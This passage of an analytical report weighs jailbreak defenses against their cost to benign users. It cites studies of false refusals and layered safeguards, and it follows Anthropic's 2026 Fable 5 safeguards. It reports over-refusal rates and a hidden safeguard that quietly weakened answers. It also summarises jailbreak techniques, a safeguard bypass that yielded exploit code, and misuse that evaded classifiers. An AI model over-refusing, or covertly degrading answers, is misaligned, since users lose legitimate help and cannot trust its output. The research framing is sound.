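Microsoft set the best-known limit on conversation length after adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes became hostile or declared its love for the user. On February 17, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each a question and a reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. The company mainly wanted to keep the chatbot from becoming confused, but a limit meant to stop jailbreaks would have affected users in the same way.

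Microsoft justified the change on its Bing blog by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure doesn't show how many people the new five-turn limit would interrupt, because a conversation passes five turns long before it reaches 50 messages. Users asked for longer chats, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day.

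In 2024, Anthropic described the attack that uses invented conversations and named it "many-shot jailbreaking". It wrote that the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely would be to shorten the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, but it preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Further training only forced attackers to supply more examples. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

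Anthropic's choice makes sense if a classifier works well enough, because a length limit can't tell harmful requests from benign ones. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million daily requests are harmful. If 1% of requests exceeded the limit, it would interrupt 999 benign requests for every harmful one even if all 100 harmful requests were among them, compared with 53 for the classifier. Each interruption might harm the user less than a block, since the user can shorten or split the text. It's unclear how much less, because Microsoft's figures describe how long people talked rather than what they lost when a chat ended, and the controlled studies below tested other defenses.

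### Accuracy and refusals under different defenses

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested seven defenses on seven models, though not in every combination. They asked 570 multiple-choice exam questions to see whether a defense made a model worse at ordinary tasks. They also sent 500 requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a mosquito, to see whether a defense made a model refuse more. An existing dataset labelled half of these requests harmless and the other half controversial, so some refusals may have been reasonable.

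One of the simplest defenses adds a short safety reminder to every prompt. The table shows its effect on six of the models.

| Model | Exam accuracy without reminder | Exam accuracy with reminder | False refusals without reminder | False refusals with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% | 82% | 9% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 66% | 8% | 38% |
| Llama 3 | 66% | 64% | 19% | 76% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 30% | 46% | 76% |
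| Vicuna | 48% | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54% | 52% | 5% | 10% |

Judged by exam scores alone, the reminder did almost no harm. GPT-4 even scored higher, perhaps because the added text led it to reason at greater length.

Other defenses did reduce accuracy. Protective text that its developers had tuned against jailbreaks cut GPT-3.5's score from 65% to 46% and Llama 2's from 31% to 2%, the largest loss. But Mai and colleagues marked answers wrong if they weren't in the requested format, so these scores measure formatting as well as knowledge. One Mistral model improved from 18% to 50% after safety training, mainly because it had learned to format its answers correctly.

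The worst result for benign users came from additional safety training on Llama 3, which raised false refusals of borderline requests from 19% to 95%. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded was below 5% before the training and rose slightly afterward, so the training added no protection in this test.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* tested 11 defenses on six open models, using ordinary questions that people had put to an assistant and XSTest, a collection of safe questions containing words that might trigger a refusal. The strangest result came from a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns too low a probability and can therefore catch jailbreaks that contain strings of gibberish. The filter refused 43% to 45% of the ordinary questions, depending on the model, whereas the unprotected models refused less than 3%. It refused a smaller share of the XSTest questions,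 between 12% and 20%.

The same filter left scores on mathematics and exam questions almost unchanged. The paper therefore recommends filters of this kind as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants. This advice is odd because the filter rejected more than two in five ordinary questions. The threshold probably caused those rejections, not the method, since the perplexity filter that Mai and colleagues tested caused no extra refusals. Real users also write short, informal and misspelled messages, which may look more improbable to a filter than a well-written exam question.

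How often a defense refuses benign requests also depends on the underlying model. One defense has the model check each request for danger before answering. With it, a Mistral model refused 68% of ordinary questions, up from 2%, while Llama 3.1 refused 4.4%, up from 1.6%. Both accepted almost no unsafe requests. A company therefore can't rely on tests of another model to tell how often a defense will cause false refusals on its own.

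Some losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for prompts and answers, did not change Llama 3.1's score on mathematical word problems, but it lowered the score from 31% to 9% on law questions and from 53% to 15% on health questions. A test limited to mathematics would have missed these losses.

The extra response time and energy that defenses required varied just as widely. One defense, which runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt, increased both by more than 400% on Llama 3.1.

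### When defenses are combined

Safeguards used together can refuse far more requests than tests of each one alone suggest. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* added seven safeguards to Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, and sent it 100 benign requests written to match harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Either of two simple text filters | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 15% |
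| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 20% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 26% |
| Guard model (a separate classifier) | 26% |
| Instruction that primes the model to refuse | 39% |
| All seven together | 83% |

The safeguards, each used alone, led the model to refuse a combined 60 of the 100 requests. The full set refused another 23, probably because some safeguards change the prompt that the others respond to. All seven together also refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

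The additional layers gave little extra protection. Against the study's main attack, the guard model alone cut the success rate from 74% to 3%, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that moved from the guard model to all seven safeguards would refuse 57 more of every 100 such benign requests.

This stack was unusually strict because any one safeguard could block a request. In the cascades described earlier, when the first classifier flags a request, it only sends it to a second classifier. The 83% therefore shows the risk of adding safeguards without testing the whole system, not how often commercial products refuse requests.

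### Requests from people defending computers

Most borderline test prompts are artificial, but people in some professions send similar requests every day. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a sanctioned exercise in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

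The refusal rate depended heavily on the task and was highest for some of the students' most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a computer's weaknesses), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% of those about responding to an attack. They refused none about reading system logs.

Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. But these words can't explain most refusals, because the published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained them and that about 255 of the 291 refusals came from requests without them. Campbell and colleagues found that such words, together with claims of authority, predicted refusals little better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole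 prompt's meaning predicted them much better. Teaching defenders to avoid a few words would probably not help them much.

Students were refused more often when they said they were authorised (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). They may have mentioned their authority mainly when asking for something risky, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the claim caused the extra refusals. In a more convincing test, the researchers removed the claims from those prompts but kept the tasks the same, and refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues also report a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a security word and a claim of authority, but their other percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

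The 12.2% includes more than flat refusals. The researchers searched the answers for typical phrases and counted an answer as refused if it gave only generic guidance or advised consulting a professional, so some of those students received part of what they needed. But a person can reword a request, while an automated security agent may fail at that step and leave the system exposed.

### Why the rates differ so much

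Results can be very different for ordinary requests. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing defenses on six models with 731 descriptions of routine programming tasks, and no defense refused any task on safety grounds. Two of the defenses filtered the input, two checked a coding agent's actions as it worked, and one changed how the prompt presented untrusted text.

Despite this result, these defenses may make the models less useful to benign users. Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether the models could still complete the tasks, and a defense can make an agent worse without making it refuse. Zero refusals in 731 tasks is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 0.4%. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would mean about 40,000 wrongful refusals.

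However, testing on routine tasks can reveal a bad defense. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds security rules to a coding agent's instructions. Rules drawn from known attacks led agents to refuse 0.11% to 0.14% of the tasks on average. Broader rules drawn from an agent's past failures sometimes led to more refusals, including 16.3% of tasks for one combination of rules and model.

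The choice of requests accounts for much of the gap between studies. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a benign one on the same topic. Five of the six filters flagged between 5% and 14% of the benign prompts. The sixth, Meta's Prompt Guard, flagged all of them, although its successor flagged none of Wu and colleagues' coding tasks.

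Several of these studies tested Llama Guard or a guard model of the same kind, which allows a rough comparison across types of request.

| Study | Benign requests | Refused or flagged with the guard model | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 731 coding tasks | 0% | Not reported |
| *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (five models) | Ordinary questions to an assistant | 2.0% to 3.2% | 1.6% to 2.8% |
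| Xin and colleagues | 417 prompts on the same topics as harmful ones | 6% | Not applicable (filter tested alone) |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 100 prompts matched to harmful ones | 26% | 8% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 400 prompts from OR-Bench | 35% | 16% |

The studies used different models and different versions of the filter, so the table is not a controlled comparison. In a cleaner example from the layered study, researchers set the threshold of the middle-layer probe so that it blocked 1% of 805 general instructions. At that threshold, the probe raised refusals of the matched benign requests from 8% to 26%.

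XSTest and OR-Bench contain borderline prompts on purpose. Their developers wanted to find requests that a model might wrongly refuse, much as a driving examiner looks for difficult junctions. A refusal rate on such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often real users meet a refusal. To get that estimate, a company must also know how common borderline requests are. If *q* is the share of benign requests that are borderline, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the refusal rates for borderline and other benign requests, then

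overall false-refusal rate = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

Suppose a system refuses 25% of borderline benign requests and 0.01% of other benign requests. Its overall refusal rate for benign requests depends on how many of them are borderline. If 1 in 1,000 is borderline, the rate is about 0.035%. If 1 in 100 is borderline, it is about 0.26%. For a security tester who sends borderline requests half the time, it is 12.5%.

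The formula also helps in interpreting production figures. Anthropic's final classifier system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. If it wrongly flagged a quarter of borderline requests, they could make up no more than 0.2% of that traffic. Either borderline requests are rare among ordinary users or the system handles them much better than the defenses in these tests do, and the average flag rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

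Researchers also count refusals differently. Wu and colleagues counted only refusals on safety grounds. The layered study counted any benign request that didn't get an answer, including the 8% that the unprotected model refused. Mai and colleagues counted even helpful answers as refusals if they opened with an apology, because the apology made them harder to use. A difference between two studies' rates may therefore reflect these choices rather than the defenses.

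People also disagree about which requests are benign. The prompts that Xin and colleagues treated as false positives included a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved and a poem about the Holocaust, both of which most people would allow. They also included instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine and a Twitter thread on the most common ways people die by suicide. A company might deliberately restrict the last two, in which case counting them as errors reflects a disagreement about policy.

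Most of the models in these studies are also small, old or both, so their exact rates probably don't apply to the strongest models of 2026, which have had different safety training. A defense can look nearly harmless on one set of requests and intolerable on another, and that finding is more likely to hold for newer models. Borderline tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a safeguard or finding the topics it handles badly, as long as nobody presents the results as an average user's experience.

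### How people react to refusals

A refusal rate shows how often users don't get an answer, but not how much they mind or what they do next. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to judge eight chatbot answers each. Participants read a question and a motive for asking it. If the question was about classic jokes, for instance, they might imagine wanting them for a coffee-table book or to use against a group of people. They then saw one of five kinds of answer, from a flat refusal to full help, and rated it on measures including helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the system again.

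The kind of answer affected people's reactions far more than the imagined motive did. People liked full help best, even when they imagined a harmful purpose. Among the alternatives, they preferred an answer that gave general information without usable details, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The nine language models the researchers examined rarely answered this way on their own.

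Zheng and colleagues designed the preferred answer to be vague, with no notice that anything was missing. Someone judging an imagined request may find this polite, but a nurse who needs a dose may waste time on the answer or act on it without realising that it is incomplete. A plain refusal would have sent her elsewhere at once. High ratings therefore don't prove that users lose less from a vague answer than from a refusal. OpenAI's safe-completions raise the same concern whenever they leave out details without saying so.

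People can even rate an answer that harms them above a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults a mix of correct and false answers to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones but more satisfying than refusals.

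Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. When the system refused two of 18 questions, giving a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with explanations, two refusals lowered average satisfaction across the session from 3.38 to 3.21. Participants rated the system's other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered, so they didn't treat refusals as a sign of care.

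Nahar and colleagues studied refusals caused by a lack of information, so the results may not carry over to safety refusals. Users may resent being treated as dangerous more than being told that the system doesn't know the answer, or they may accept a safety rule more readily than a system that seems incompetent. The effect of frequency is still relevant to jailbreak defenses, because a polite explanation that satisfies an occasional user may not satisfy a specialist who is blocked many times a day.

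Some losses come after the refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, 2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 about refusals in conversations about mental health. Participants included mental health professionals and people who used language models for support. Their experience of a refusal began with their expectations of the model and continued through the wording, any referral to other help, and what happened afterward. A benchmark that sends one prompt and records one refusal misses most of this. The sample is too small to show how often such refusals hurt people, but a person in distress who stops looking for help after a refusal clearly loses more than a few minutes.

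Less evidence exists about what users do after a refusal. Campbell and colleagues' rewording test suggests that removing a claim of authority would avoid little more than a third of the refusals among those requests, but the researchers did the rewording and knew what to remove. A user who doesn't know what triggered the refusal may do worse. To study whether users would leave, Zheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to use the system again, but this measures stated intent about a chatbot they encountered in a paid study.

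### A measurement that would settle the size of the burden

Benign users' total loss depends on how often they are blocked and how much they lose each time. Laboratory studies measure false-refusal rates on chosen prompts, and companies publish averages across their traffic. Neither shows what a blocked user would have achieved if the safeguard had allowed the request.

A company could measure how its blocks affect users with a randomised experiment. It would take requests from the outer part of its safety margin, which it blocks despite considering them very unlikely to do harm. For a few weeks, it would answer these requests for a random half of its users and keep blocking them for the other half. Both groups would send the same mix of requests, so any later difference between them would be an effect of the blocks.

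The company could then compare how long users took to get a usable answer, how many attempts they made, whether they gave up, and whether they were still using the product a month later. It would also need to ask a sample of them what happened outside the product, because its records wouldn't show whether a biologist abandoned her question or found the answer in a textbook. The assumed $1.50 per block would be too high if most blocked users got an equally good answer within a minute, and far too low if many lost a day's work.

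A company running this experiment would need about 9,500 people in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 58% in the share of users who return. In the earlier example, the classifier blocked about 5,000 benign requests a day. If each came from a different user and lay in the outer part of the margin, four days of traffic would be enough. Results for virologists or security testers would take longer, and the company should report them separately.

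Some users also avoid sensitive questions because they expect a refusal, and a count of blocked requests doesn't include those questions. To measure this effect, the company would have to keep each user in the same group for the whole experiment and compare everything the two groups did, including the range of topics they raised. It could also test limits on conversation length by giving randomly chosen users a longer limit and seeing whether they finished more of their work.

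The method's one serious restriction is that it can't be used for the most dangerous subjects. A company can't responsibly unblock requests about nerve agents, for example, to see how much chemists benefit. It would have to rely instead on expert review of blocked requests and interviews with the people who sent them, which are both less reliable. But the dispute is mainly about the outer part of the margin, where the experiment would be safe and informative.

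## What the release of Claude Fable 5 showed

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic tightened and loosened Claude Fable 5's safeguards several times and published figures for some of the changes. This is the best-documented case of a company publicly changing how strictly it guards a model. The evidence is rougher than a randomised experiment would provide, because each change applied to all users at once and left no comparison group.

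### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8, including some harmless ones. beSpacific's *Anthropic's Ambitious Claims Versus Reality* relays reports from The Verge that Fable 5 often handed over questions about what mitochondria are and how mRNA vaccines work. A student probably lost little, because Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. The filter also caught questions from patients. When Anthropic narrowed the filter in August, it expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results or symptoms.

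Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers blocked whole kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives no Fable score on ProgramBench, a programming test, because the classifiers block the task. In the test, a model receives a compiled program, the form a computer runs rather than the code people write, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Attackers study compiled programs to find flaws, but the programs in ProgramBench include ordinary tools for searching text and processing video.

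Programmers could trigger the filter without doing any security work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of trials, at least four times the rate for sessions overall. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

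The model's own refusals account for very little of this. With no classifier running, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign prompts on sensitive topics through the developer interface and 0.59% on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version. A company that reported only the model's over-refusal rate would have missed most of what Fable 5's users complained about.

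### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5's fourth new safeguard worked without notifying users. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises the card, the methods were changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and making small adjustments to its weights.

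Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the measure weakened about 30% of the answers they received.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, told followers he was appalled to lose access for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the suspicion that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research. Goldman reported that by June 10 the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard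 visible.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weak points, and that making it robust takes time. The company could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called choosing the hidden safeguard the wrong tradeoff. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

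Anthropic's reasoning was sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees a block learns which wording to change, and a company that hides the block can use a smaller safety margin. But a hidden error harms the person it affects more than a visible one does. A user who sees a notice can reword the request or try another model, while a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may spend days on bad code or drop an idea that would have worked.

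Suppose the hidden safeguard wrongly affects 100 requests and a visible one would wrongly affect 1,000. At $1.50 each, the visible errors would cost users $1,500. The hidden errors would cost more if each wasted over $15 of a user's time, which is about an hour at Herley's rate. Users also can't report errors they don't know about, so nobody outside Anthropic could check how few there were. Even users whose answers were never weakened couldn't be sure of that.

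### The export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using either model. It could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' technique for making Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models.

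If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. But this account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to present the incident as minor. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique, not to jailbreaks in general. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging but did not publish how many more. An outsider therefore can't weigh the added protection against the additional false positives.

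Since weaker models could do the same work, the extra blocks on programmers probably prevented very little misuse.

They may also have helped by ending the suspension. During those 19 days people could still use Opus 4.8, the model that already answered flagged requests, so the suspension was like a fallback in every session. At a fallback rate of 5% and a steady number of sessions per day, the classifiers would take about 380 days to divert as many sessions. A stricter classifier that makes another suspension less likely could be worth some false positives, even to the people it blocks.

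This benefit comes from satisfying a regulator, though, so a company should count it separately from any reduction in misuse. Otherwise a filter that mainly reassures officials will appear to stop attackers.

### The biology update in August

Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier on August 7. To build it, the company rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, describing benign uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

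The better filter arrived 59 days after the launch, so Anthropic's estimate that waiting for it would take "weeks or months" was reasonable. But the suspension took up 19 of those days, so the early release gave the public only about 40 extra days of use. Anthropic also says it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. If it had done so earlier, it might have needed the broad filter for less time, or not at all.

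The 85% is an average over all biology fallbacks, and the gains went mainly to people with everyday, educational or clinical questions. The remaining blocks still left the model unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

An average can mislead. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 sessions fall back, 3,000 of them because of biology, and that 450 of those 3,000 belong to professional virologists and toxicologists. If an update removed only the other 2,550, biology fallbacks would drop by 85% and the overall rate would drop from 5% to 2.45%, but the professionals, who bear the heaviest burden, would be blocked as often as before.

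Their fallback answers may still have improved, because by August blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. The 85% figure wouldn't reflect this, since it counts fallbacks without measuring how much worse the substitute answers were.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. According to the website gmagazine, cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fell by roughly 60%.

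Anthropic's policy now let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It still blocked searching for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often because they usually lack the source code. At the same time, Anthropic widened the safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. It expected far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more than Opus 5 had.

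The 60% therefore mixes two kinds of improvement. A more accurate classifier helps benign users without helping attackers. Permitting something a company used to block also helps benign users, but it may help some attackers too, a risk the company previously refused to take.

A 60% fall in interventions could come mostly from the new policy or mostly from better accuracy. Of 1,000 interventions under the old system, 500 might concern the search for flaws in source code, 300 might concern real attack work, and 200 might be mistakes about routine coding. If the new policy removes the first 500 and better accuracy halves the mistakes, 400 interventions remain, and policy accounts for five-sixths of the fall. If instead 100 concerned source code, 300 still concerned attack work, and 600 were mistakes, of which the new classifier avoided 500, the total would also fall to 400, but accuracy would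 account for five-sixths of the fall.

To separate the two, a company could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of requests and have experts mark which ones each policy allows. If the new classifier blocks fewer of the requests that both policies allow, its accuracy has improved. Anthropic did part of this by sampling cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and using a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, including secure coding and repairs to known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, so accuracy probably improved, although Anthropic partly credits the revised policy here too.

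The size of the fall also depends on the starting point, because Anthropic had tightened the cybersecurity classifier in July. If there were 100 interventions at launch, 150 in August after the tightening, and 60 in September, the fall would be 60% since August but 40% since launch. gmagazine doesn't specify which comparison its figure uses.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved partners. The August and September reductions can't be used to estimate how often Fable 5.2 falls back, because Anthropic can widen the margin again for a more capable model, as it did for Fable 5.1.

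### What the safeguards cost in capability

Each Fable model differs from its Mythos counterpart only in its safeguards, so the difference between their test scores is an unusually direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce capability. The table gives the results Anthropic published for both.

| Test | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer), version 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
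| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software), version 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), version 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), version 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder command-line tasks), version 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary software repairs, but a gap appeared on the command-line tests. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores on some tests to its safeguards, including the fallback to Opus 4.8.

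Anthropic also published the fallback rate for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was 20.9% of trials. If the whole 3.7-point gap arose in those trials, they lost about 18 points on average. Yet Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the full test, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 may be especially weak on the tasks that triggered the classifiers, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower scores. Chance could also account for some of the gap.

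The larger gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is harder to interpret. Its 66 tasks include computational biology, which could easily trigger a classifier. TechSpot also notes that Mythos 5.1 got its higher score under more permissive safety settings. But each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the true gap could plausibly be between about 0 and 10 points. Anthropic does not report how many of Fable 5.1's trials fell back, or how much of the gap the safeguards caused.

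The 5.1-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing what share of trials fell back. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test. If the trials that fell back did as well as Opus 5 does on average, about 59% of trials would have had to fall back to produce the gap. If all of them failed, 8% would have been enough. The same gap could therefore mean that the safeguards slightly weaken a great deal of work or that they make a small part of it fail.

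In either case, the public gained more from the new model than it lost to the safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 13.8 points higher than Fable 5, nearly three times the gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This supports Anthropic's argument that releasing a strong model with broad filters is better for most users than not releasing it. But such a release does not help people whose work consists mainly of the blocked tasks.

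Fallback also made Fable harder to evaluate independently. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. A published score for Fable 5 could therefore include tasks done by Opus 4.8.

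The substitute model can be less well behaved as well as less capable. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks to older models switched on, the system did slightly worse on several measures of good behaviour, because the older models were less reliable on them. The older models were also less capable of helping an attacker, so this probably added little danger.

### Whether misuse changed

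Anthropic's announcements of these changes contain no figures on whether misuse rose or fell afterward. They also omit the false-positive rate on real traffic, the fallback rate for each profession, and the share of harmful biology requests that the classifier caught before and after August. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much the burden on benign users fell, but not how much protection against misuse the company gave up in return.

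An 85% drop in biology fallbacks does not show whether the launch filter was preventing misuse. The requests that Anthropic stopped blocking may have been harmless, in which case the filter frustrated a great many people and prevented almost no misuse. Or a few of them may have come from people who now get help they should not have. Anthropic says the change lets through benign requests, which supports the first possibility, but this relies on the company's own judgement of which requests are benign.

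Anthropic could test this with the Fable conversations it stores. It could draw a random sample of the biology requests that the old classifier would have blocked and the new one allows, and ask experts how many of the answers gave real help towards a weapon. This would reduce some users' privacy, and the sample size needed would depend on how severe the harm is. If experts found no harmful request among 3,000, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, which is about the threshold for blocking requests related to ordinary fraud in the earlier calculation. For a harm of $1.5 million per answer, the threshold was about 1 in a million, so experts would have to read about 3 million requests without finding a harmful one to show that the rate was probably below it. Automated searches could make the task manageable by picking out the most suspicious conversations, but the result would then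 depend on how well those searches recognise disguised requests.

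## How much misuse the defenses prevent

A company can count the requests its safeguards block, but not the attacks they prevent. A block prevents harm only if the sender is trying to cause harm, would have done better with the model's help, doesn't get past the safeguard on a later attempt, and doesn't find equally good help elsewhere.

### From a blocked request to prevented harm

Multiplying these conditions together gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Let *N* be the number of people who try to use the model for an attack in a year, and *g* the amount by which an unprotected model would raise each person's chance of success. Let *k* be the share of them whom the safeguards stop, *s* the share of those stopped who find an equally good substitute, and *D* the damage from a successful attack. Then

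prevented harm = *N* × *g* × *k* × (1 − *s*) × *D*

The earlier threshold calculations used a single figure, *H*, for the extra harm from answering a harmful request. *H* depends on *g*, *s* and *D*.

Suppose 100 people a year seek a model's help with an attack, and an unprotected model would raise each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The safeguards stop 80 of them, but 70% of those 80 switch to another model that works as well. The safeguards then prevent 100 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48 successful attacks a year, or about one every two years, although the company's records would show 80 people stopped.

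Even this estimate may be too high, because safeguards probably stop amateurs more often than experts. If the model would have added only 0.5 points for each of the 80 people stopped, and 8 points for each of the 20 who got through, the average would still be 2 points, but the safeguards would prevent only 0.12 attacks a year, a quarter of the first estimate.

### Reports of attempted misuse

AI companies publish reports on some of the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run over 4,700 fake dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all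 of that group's requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

People do try to misuse models, and the safeguards miss some of these attempts. Anthropic chose the cases in the report because they were notable and new, not typical, so the report doesn't estimate how many attempts the safeguards stopped. Someone who gives up after a single refusal is unlikely to appear in such a report, although stopping people this way may be the most common way that safeguards succeed.

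Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. The stricter safeguards on those models may be the reason. However, Fable 5 was publicly available for at most about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, and attackers may have kept using the models they already had.

Five cases concern biology, and they are among the best public evidence on potentially catastrophic misuse. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to receive the requests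 that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this subject, so all the exchanges were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimated that these two models gave mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

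In the other three cases, the classifiers blocked little or nothing. Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for one user in about an hour, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Two other users worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, so most of this work got through.

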